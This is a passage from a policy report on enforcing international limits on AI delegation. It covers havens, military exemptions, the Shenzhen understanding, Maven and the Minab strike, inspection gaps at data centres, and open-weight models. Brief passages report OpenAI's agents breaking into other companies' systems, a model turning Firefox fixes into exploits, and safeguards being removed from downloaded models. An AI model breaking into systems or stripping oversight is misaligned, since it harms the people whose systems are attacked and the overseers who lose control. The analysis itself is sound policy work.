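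Albania's economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, according to the government's Media and Information Agency. In November Rama presented a new purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Most limits on delegation allow AI to analyse risk for an official who makes the decision. So far Albania is not a haven for unrestricted automation and has barely tested it.

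### Whether lax or strict rules spread

Havens would matter more if they led other countries to lower their standards. ProMarket describes governments competing for AI investment while companies play them off against each other, and there are signs of this among the largest markets. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and that its president signed an order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state rules. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* reports that the EU's member governments backed a delay of up to 16 months for rules on high-risk AI in March 2026, partly because they feared falling behind in technology.

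Neither is a haven, because both set rules mainly for their own large markets. Their loosening may still do more damage than any small country could, since it lowers the standard that everyone else must compete against. It's hard to say how much of the loosening came from competition and how much from difficulty applying the rules. The delay was partly meant to give the EU time to finish its technical standards.

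Online businesses can also move quickly. In July 2017 American regulators signalled that they would enforce securities law against some sales of digital tokens. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sellers then turned to Europe. It notes that relocation was potentially cheap because buyers anywhere could take part, but that a shift could have other explanations. A lender with little more than a registered address could move about as easily.

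Strict rules in a large market can also spread to other countries. A company that must redesign a product for European customers may sell the new version everywhere because making two versions costs more. Foreign governments may copy the law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses both routes for the EU's AI rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that investment flows towards regulated markets and cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. It also cites a 2023 warning from OpenAI's chief executive that the company might leave the EU over its regulations. OpenAI stayed, which suggests that it valued access to a rich market more than freedom from its rules.

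The claim about investment is less convincing for AI, since the United States has comparatively light federal rules and attracts far more AI investment than any other country. The broader argument also works better for a product's design than for limits on delegation. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI system into line with the EU AI Act. A company pays most of that once, so extending the compliant version to a million customers elsewhere costs little more. A loan officer, however, costs $10 per application, so extending that protection to a million foreign applicants would cost another $10 million. The lender can also easily keep officers for one country's customers and drop them for another's. Companies probably won't apply limits on delegation abroad voluntarily, so these limits will spread mainly if governments copy them.

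### Why data centres are harder to move

A company can change its registered address in days, but a data centre needs land, a large power supply, fast cables and chips that few firms can make. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud computing that found most advanced AI capacity in a small number of countries. Many other countries have only enough to run trained models, or none. This may strongly limit which countries can serve as havens, depending on how much computing the delegated work needs.

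Automating small decisions takes little computing power. Suppose one advanced chip generates 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and a loan decision takes 20,000 tokens. The chip could then make 4,320 decisions a day, and 16 such chips could make about 69,000, as many as 2,160 loan officers. Almost any country could host 16 chips. A lender might not even need chips in the haven, because it could keep its registered address there and rent computing in a country that is party to the agreement.

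Automated research would be hard for a haven to host because it uses so much AI. A company with 1,000 researchers who each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher would need $2.4 million of it a day. A haven that wanted this business would need large data centres, which take years to build and which other governments could spot fairly easily. It would also need a steady supply of chips, and the countries that make them might be parties to the agreement.

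Countries with money, energy and friendly chip suppliers are best able to become havens for heavy automation. The United Arab Emirates has all three, and in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. As long as a haven imports its replacement chips, supplier countries can make further deliveries depend on how customers use them. That influence weakens once a haven has enough chips for the work it wants to sell, because existing chips keep working for years after deliveries stop.

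## Military and national-security exemptions

A state can avoid limits on AI delegation without a foreign haven if it negotiates an exemption for its armed forces and intelligence agencies. The agreement then binds its banks and ministries, but the state remains a holdout in the areas where falling behind a rival is most dangerous. Sanctions on non-members don't apply to it because it is a member in good standing.

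### Exclusions in existing AI law

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, both exclude military uses of AI. Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation sells or uses them. A private company that runs targeting software for a defence ministry is therefore exempt, as the ministry is. Article 3 of the convention excludes matters "relating to national defence". It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions.

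Military and national-security exemptions exist partly for legal reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its work. Secrecy is another reason, since an inspector who could check whether an officer really makes each targeting decision would learn how the army chooses its targets.

The main reason for the exemptions is probably competition. A French bank competes largely with other banks under the same Act, so a rule that raises all their costs does it little harm. But the French army has to plan for Russia, which neither text binds.

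Granting a state an exemption doesn't guarantee that it will join. American negotiators won an exclusion from the Kyoto Protocol for fuel burned in multilateral military operations, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Trump administration prefers to call AI "SI", short for "super intelligence". The understanding appears to be the first between the two countries on AI in warfare that goes beyond nuclear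 weapons.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have published a text of their understanding on military AI, and neither has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Beijing's account is much vaguer than Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same sentence and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". Neither report mentions weapons or military decisions. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Xi had already said in Washington in September that AI should always be under human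 control, so the sentence is not evidence of a new promise.

Trump said only that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The evidence for the military commitment is therefore an interview with one American official, who was listing the trip's achievements, which Reuters considered few. But Beijing doesn't seem to have contradicted the official, and it had accepted similar language about nuclear weapons two years earlier.

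Bessent also described the commitment in two very different ways, speaking of "any military decisions" and of "major" actions or operations.

| What the AI does without a person | Barred if the rule covers any military decision | Barred if the rule covers only major operations |
|---|---|---|
| Launches an air campaign | Yes | Yes |
| Finds and kills one soldier with a drone | Yes | Probably not |
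| Shoots down an incoming missile | Yes | No |

"Involved" is a weak word. A colonel who approves a list of a thousand targets at once is involved in every strike on those targets, even if he hasn't looked at any of them.

If the two governments write the promise down using "SI", the American name for AI, either could claim that it covers only true superintelligence, not its current targeting software. Beijing hasn't objected to the term, and in September a foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

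The understanding covers no one else. Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen the same day and issued a joint declaration with Trump and Xi. The declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Ukraine, Israel, Iran and Turkey, which make many of the drones used in recent wars, are also outside the understanding.

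The United States and China can at least discuss the details in the regular AI talks they agreed to in September. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

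Military competition is the main reason governments want to delegate decisions in war, though Bessent said the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Earlier promises and the UN talks

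The earlier promise on nuclear weapons is clearer. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use them. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that Biden's administration had set a similar rule for itself a month earlier, while China had resisted saying so publicly. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the agreement took a year of difficult diplomacy, and no further talks had followed by May 2026.

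Nuclear launch is the easiest case for limiting AI delegation, because each state has its own reason to keep humans in charge, even though it can't verify that its rivals do the same. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little by responding to a warning within seconds, and the warning may be false. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false.

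Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and whose latest public version dates from 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, and weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from it. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can change it without other countries' agreement.

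States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Their expert group had a mandate to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so any one state can block a result. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. Five states opposed it, including the United States and Russia. Most of the world could write a treaty without those five, but it would not bind the United States or Russia, the two largest nuclear powers.

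Voluntary declarations also have holdouts. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

CNAS thinks the two countries could still agree on modest measures that prevent accidents without unrealistically limiting military innovation. Governments will probably accept no more than that while they believe that requiring human approval would lose them battles.

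### The speed argument

Suppose two armies locate each other's artillery at the same moment. One lets software fire immediately. The other waits two minutes for an officer's approval, and its guns are destroyed in that time. An army that expects this will refuse to promise that an officer will approve each strike, or will break the promise when war starts, and its enemy will reason the same way.

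Human approval is too slow for some weapons. An anti-ship missile that flies 900 metres a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away will hit the ship in 33 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to approve each defensive shot can approve only six in that time, so a ship attacked by twenty missiles at once will probably sink.

Navies delegated the decision to fire at incoming missiles long ago. The American Phalanx gun, in service since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at them by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. A person still decides when to switch it on, but nobody approves the individual shots. Each shot usually requires little judgment, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile.

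During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

An agreement could permit automatic defence against incoming weapons and still require a person to choose targets on the ground. The argument that human decisions are too slow is much weaker for fixed targets such as bridges and barracks, which will still be there in an hour. Mobile targets fall in between. A missile truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes, but an officer can often approve the attack in advance and let a drone follow the truck.

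The exception for defence would need a clear limit, because an army under fire would be tempted to count return fire as defence. A battery that shoots down a rocket is defending itself, but one that also fires back at the launch site is choosing a target on the ground, where there may be houses.

### Ukraine's drones

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards autonomy more than the need for fast reactions has. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, and enemy jammers often cut the link in the last few hundred metres. Developers have written software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way on its own.

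Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven, so the same stock of drones hits five times as many targets.

But a person still picks the target in this arrangement. The software takes over the flying, which a rule on human decisions needn't restrict, so a party that followed the rule would keep nearly all of the fivefold gain. Both armies also resist jamming without autonomy by flying drones on a thin optical cable that unspools behind them. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control to the end.

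A rule against drones choosing their own targets would become a serious handicap if armies wanted drones to hunt beyond communications range. A drone that loses contact before it finds a target must either choose one itself or return without attacking. The rule would also be a handicap when one pilot controls many drones. If a pilot launches a hundred drones that all reach their targets within two minutes, the pilot has an average of 1.2 seconds to decide on each target. An army with many more drones than pilots would gain a great deal by letting the drones choose, and this seems to be the best case for the speed argument outside air defence.

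A side that delegates to AI may still lose something. Software that recognises tanks can mistake a tractor for one, and an enemy who knows how the software works can build decoys for it. If both armies fire automatically, a mistake could also become a battle before anyone understood what had happened. That risk gives each side some reason to hold back if the other does, as in the trust dilemma, although a side that was losing might not care.

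### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the delegation of targeting on a much larger scale. The South China Morning Post reported in May that the US military had used AI more extensively there than in any earlier conflict. The military's main system was Maven, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to analyse drone video and is now built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff match them with weapons.

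Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Human reviewers could keep up with that pace by working in parallel. Spending half an hour on each target would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The United States could easily spare that many people, and they could have checked fixed targets in the weeks before the war.

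Maven saves time mainly in finding and sorting targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an American Army corps using it could match a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. An army could keep that saving and still have an officer study each target properly.

One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part,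 if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision.

If Amodei is right about that, the Minab strike would have satisfied the Shenzhen understanding, because a human was involved. Whether a limit on delegation would have helped depends on which explanation is correct. Old intelligence can mislead people without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. If old intelligence was the whole cause at Minab, requiring human approval would have changed nothing unless the approver had newer information than the software. If officers ignored warnings because the system's list looked authoritative, or because they had too many targets to get through, then the way the military delegated was part of the cause, and a minimum review time might have helped.

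Human review adds little when the reviewer has only seconds. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target in Gaza by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently. An agreement that counted a 20-second look as a human decision would do almost nothing to constrain an army or protect people. A useful rule would have to specify how long the reviewer has and what they must check, but armed forces keep those details secret.

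### How exemptions spread

Armies buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to civilian customers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Companies can use what they learn about making military agents work without supervision to improve the agents they sell to banks.

The EU's drafters foresaw part of this problem. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the rules apply to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes and to military systems that the police later adopt. The word "exclusively" therefore limits the exemption. A shipyard that uses one purchasing agent for both frigates and ferries has to comply, but if it ran a separate copy for each, the frigate copy would be exempt even though it does the same work.

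The Council of Europe convention has a broader exemption. It lets parties leave out activities "related to" protecting national security, which a government could take to include power grids, ports or food supply. Exempting AI research would be the most serious case. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, a laboratory's research is national defence, and a limit on delegating research to AI wouldn't apply to the companies with the most to gain from breaking it.

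Contractors can also impose limits that their governments don't want. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's refusal can slow an army down, but competitors know the army can turn to them instead.

Data centres are harder still to divide, because the same chips can be used to plan air strikes and to approve loans. Governments already worry about who is using rented chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. If a military exemption covered a whole building, a company with a defence contract could also do its civilian work there under the exemption.

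### Inspecting military data centres

The MIRI draft agreement tries to avoid a full exemption by using lighter physical inspections at sensitive sites. These inspections mainly have to establish that nobody is training a forbidden model.

Inspectors can't verify through occasional visits that a military site is staying under the draft's training limit. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could reach that limit in about 28 hours, so an inspector who came once a month could miss twenty such runs. Some equipment would have to stay in place between visits, such as seals on the racks or slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could check both without seeing what the military was computing.

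Arms control agreements have similarly let states keep secrets while inspectors count or sample dangerous material. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection can cover sensitive displays, log off its computers and offer inspectors a random selection of rooms. Under the standard inspection agreement for the NPT, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, but it must tell inspectors how much it has withdrawn.

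Lighter inspection suits a ban on training much better than a limit on delegation, because only the targeting records show whether an officer really chose a target, and armies would be extremely reluctant to show those to foreigners. As a partial remedy, each army could keep sealed, time-stamped records of who approved each strike and when, and open some of them to an agreed investigator after a disaster like Minab. This wouldn't catch small-scale cheating, and a state at war might refuse to open any records, but those it did open could show whether a person had half an hour or twenty seconds to decide.

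## Open-weight models and agents run on private hardware

Inspectors have almost nothing to find when an AI agent runs on an office server or a gaming computer, whereas they can at least look for the building that houses a military data centre. People can run such agents because some developers publish their models' weights, or parameters. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, describes a range from fully closed models, which only the developer can use, to models that anyone may download. Few developers that publish weights also release their training data and code, which many people think a model needs to count as open source.

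A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can log requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently gives up these options when it releases weights, because people can copy the files and run them where nobody is monitoring. They can also remove the developer's safeguards.

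Providers of closed models could do much of the enforcing of a limit on delegation. A law might require them to make their agents wait for a person's approval before granting a loan or dismissing an employee. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the software around it and can leave that step out.

### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind closed models. That summer AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January.

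Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. The resulting gap in months doesn't show how much better the best closed model is now. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months before it, but the best closed model by then scored 60 (yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026).

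The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions aren't published. Developers may train with the public tests in mind, so the longer gap is probably closer to what a user would notice.

Delegation depends less on the gap between open and closed models than on whether a model is good enough for the job. A bookkeeper doesn't need an AI that can prove new theorems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models crossed an important threshold last summer. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that bring Anthropic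 more than $65 billion a year.

Most of the strong open-weight models in Epoch AI's May data come from four Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai. Among American companies, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under a licence that restricts its use.

### What it takes to run one

The main hardware requirement is memory, because a model runs slowly unless its weights fit on the chips that do the calculating. Engineers often compress each weight to half a byte, which slightly reduces quality. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card. The largest published models are far bigger. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from the Chinese magazine South Reviews, gives 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and more than 2 trillion for Kimi K3.

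| Model size | Example | Memory for the weights | Smallest hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | Qwen3.6 27B | 14 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |
| 120 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | One H100 with 80 GB |
| 1.6 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | Ten H100s |
| 2 trillion | Slightly smaller than Kimi K3 | 1,000 GB | Thirteen H100s |

A working system needs somewhat more memory than this to hold the text it is processing, but a small firm could probably still run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on fewer than 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared chips. At 2025 prices, ten H100s would cost a little over $300,000.

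Most small firms would rent instead. In an AISI comparison, a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At DeepSeek's rate, the earlier 20,000-token loan decision would cost about a fortieth of a cent. It might cost more per token than the cyberattack, because agents on long runs reread much of their own text, which providers often bill at a discount. But even at a hundred times the price, it would cost under 3 cents, compared with $10 for the loan officer.

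A home computer is slower but still useful. If a gaming card produced 30 tokens a second, it could make about 130 such loan decisions a day, as many as four loan officers make, though the decisions would be worse because a model that fits on the card is weaker. One commenter on *How far behind are open models* has access to strong closed models but sometimes prefers a 27-billion-parameter one for programming because it "forces tight supervision". That need for supervision is also a reason not to let the model work alone.

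Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the best models of any kind within a year. If that still holds, a gaming computer can now run models roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling in late 2025. But in March 2026, OpenAI's own agents still couldn't finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so a household that delegated long jobs entirely would probably see most of them fail.

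### Why limits on training miss them

Several published models took more computation to train than the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. If the draft took effect, nobody could legally train these models again, but everyone who had already downloaded them could still run them.

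The ceiling also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so a training run that now takes two years on 16 H100s would take about 27 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
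|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 11 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 14 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 7 weeks |

By the fifth year the run would need fewer than 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. A single invention could also bring these dates forward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

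The table assumes that research continues at its recent pace, and the draft would restrict such research for this reason. If the restriction worked, the figures in the first row would stay roughly accurate for much longer. Otherwise, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous training, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them morally undesirable whether or not it could work.

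Few people would train a model themselves, but a single group could train one and publish it for everyone else. A limit on training therefore has to stop every group that would publish a model, while a limit on delegation has to deal with everyone who uses the models already published.

### One bad user and a million ordinary ones

A single person with a capable model can do serious damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The harm from such attacks depends on the worst user and on what the model can do. If the police stop 18 of 20 people planning attacks, the other two may still bring down a hospital's computers.

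Ordinary users cause harm in aggregate, though none does much damage alone. Suppose a country requires a qualified person to check every set of accounts, and 100 equal bookkeeping firms share the market. A firm that lets an agent do the checking can charge less and take on three times as many clients. If one firm does this, it gets 3% of the market and the others lose 2% of their clients. If 20 do, they get 60% of the market and each of the others loses half its clients. Most of those firms would then have to drop the human check too or persuade the government to repeal the rule.

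Aggregate harm is easier to contain because enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. If inspectors caught 18 of the 20 firms, the remaining two would have 6% of the market and the honest firms would lose about 4% of their clients, which an agreement could survive. Firms that cheat on a large scale are also easier to find than households, because they file tax returns, employ people and often need a licence. For example, a bookkeeper who triples their clients without adding staff should attract an auditor's attention.

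The hardest work to police is often work that no agreement would cover. Freelancers sell translations, designs and software to strangers online, but few people would want an international treaty that required a person to choose each word of a translation. Agreements are more likely to cover loans, dismissals, medical treatment and court judgments, and organisations that a regulator can identify make most of those decisions.

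Suppose a million private landlords, with one or two flats each, let AI agents choose their tenants. None of them would displace an employee, and no regulator could inspect them all. But if most of the agents ran on the same two or three open-weight models, a flaw in those models could lead most of these landlords to reject the same people. Landlords who still chose tenants themselves would face no competitive pressure to use an agent, but that wouldn't help the people who were rejected.

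Scattered illegal use within one country also gives other countries little reason to leave an agreement. A bookkeeper in Lyon who cheats takes clients from other bookkeepers in Lyon, not from firms in Osaka. France might even fall less far behind countries outside the agreement, because some of its firms would benefit from delegating illegally. More likely, the agreement would stay in force formally while people made fewer and fewer of the decisions it was meant to protect. An agreement is more likely to unravel over services that cross borders easily, such as online lending, because one country's cheats compete with another's honest firms.

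The music industry's fight against file sharing suggests that governments shouldn't rely on punishing users. Between 2003 and 2008, American record companies accused about 35,000 people of sharing songs illegally, but illegal sharing continued. It became much less attractive once cheap streaming services offered nearly every song legally. Similarly, bookkeepers would have less reason to cheat if it became cheap to have a qualified person check their work, for example because software had already marked the few entries that needed human judgment.

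### Arguments for and against openness

A company that controls a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or withdraw it from a country. AISI notes that users can depend on an open-weight model because no provider can alter their copy. They can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and pay only for computing. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, which some of AISI's safety research requires.

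Scher and colleagues warn that, as things stand, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Defenders of openness share this fear but conclude that as many people as possible should have their own powerful AI. If a few companies ran every agent, every bank and household that delegated to AI would depend on them. A small state with its own copy of a good model can at least get advice that no foreign company can switch off.

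Open-weight models don't ensure that decisions are still made by humans, however. If a million firms each replaced their managers with an independent agent, power would be less concentrated among AI companies, but people would still lose their influence over the economy.

Openness can also help defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, considers that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

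Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that some technologies, especially biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. They expect that, without intervention, developers will release very capable open models that help malicious actors build such weapons. Both also wrote the MIRI draft, so they are on the same side of the debate, but this argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

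Supporters and critics of open models often have different models in mind. The case against openness is strongest for models that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a single misuse could outweigh many everyday benefits. It is weak for a model that drafts invoices, which can be of real benefit to small firms. AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable open ones. Requiring developers to wait some months before publishing a model could lengthen that period without ending open release. But it wouldn't do much to limit delegation, because it would only delay when a lender could replace a loan officer with an open model.

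### Current rules in China, the EU and the United States

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, whose government has begun to regulate their export. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover transferring or deploying restricted models abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the model would stay on its provider's servers.

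荣 reports that under the draft, a large model would be restricted if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Training on "important data" would also make it restricted, and training on "core data" would make its export illegal. The draft would also restrict technology for agents that can, for example, break a job into at least 20 linked steps with stated accuracy, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools.

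Technology that is already public is exempt, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also stresses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but its weights are on Hugging Face, so in practice the draft wouldn't restrict it. The same goes for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall these models.

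An unpublished model isn't in the public domain, so the state could still decide whether it is ever published. AsiaOne reports that the proposal would simplify licensing for open-source exports, and that companies have had to register certain transfers since the day it was made. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. For now, the government seems to be letting its leading publishers release their models.

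China could stop allowing open-weight releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping praised open source in a July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks China hasn't decided how to balance the two. China also has commercial reasons to keep allowing releases. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for the US Congress, examines how open models reinforce China's industrial dominance. None of these motives concerns keeping decisions in human hands, but a government that can block releases for other reasons could also block them for that one.

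The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence from most of the technical documentation that other developers owe regulators and customers. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are all below that level.

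The Act is stricter about use. Once the EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI apply, a small lender that runs a downloaded model on its own server will have the same duties as a bank that uses a closed one, including human oversight of credit decisions. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A limit on delegation should probably also cover small firms and exempt personal use.

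The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web, the framework has not covered open models so far.

### Who can still restrain private use

Publishers are the easiest to reach because there are few of them, and an agreement that included China would cover most of the important ones. But it would not affect models already released, and a single publisher outside it could supply rule-breakers in every member country. A holdout losing to American companies might publish a strong model to undercut them, which would also help bookkeepers and landlords abroad evade the rules without any direct contact with the holdout.

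Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, but other sites and file-sharing networks will soon carry copies. Cloud companies have more influence over how models are used. Few small firms will buy ten H100s, so most that want a strong open-weight model will rent one from a company that runs it for them. That company knows its customers, and the parties could require it to build in the same pause for human approval that they require of closed providers. Customers who objected could buy their own hardware or rent it in a haven, but the extra effort would discourage some.

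Chip sellers can track H100s but not gaming cards, which shops have already sold to millions of people. Chip controls could therefore restrict the strongest open models but not those small enough to run on a home computer. As these smaller models improve, the controls would cover less of the work that a firm might want to delegate.

Insurers and customers can require human checks without knowing which model a firm uses or where it runs. An insurer could refuse to cover a bookkeeper's mistakes unless a named person had checked the accounts, much as some insurers won't pay for a burglary if the owner left the door unlocked. A large company could require the same of its suppliers and ask to see the records. These checks work best on firms with reputations, contracts and assets to lose. They would miss a landlord with one flat, and a client who only wants cheap accounts has no reason to ask who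 checked them.

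## Ownerless agents and criminal networks

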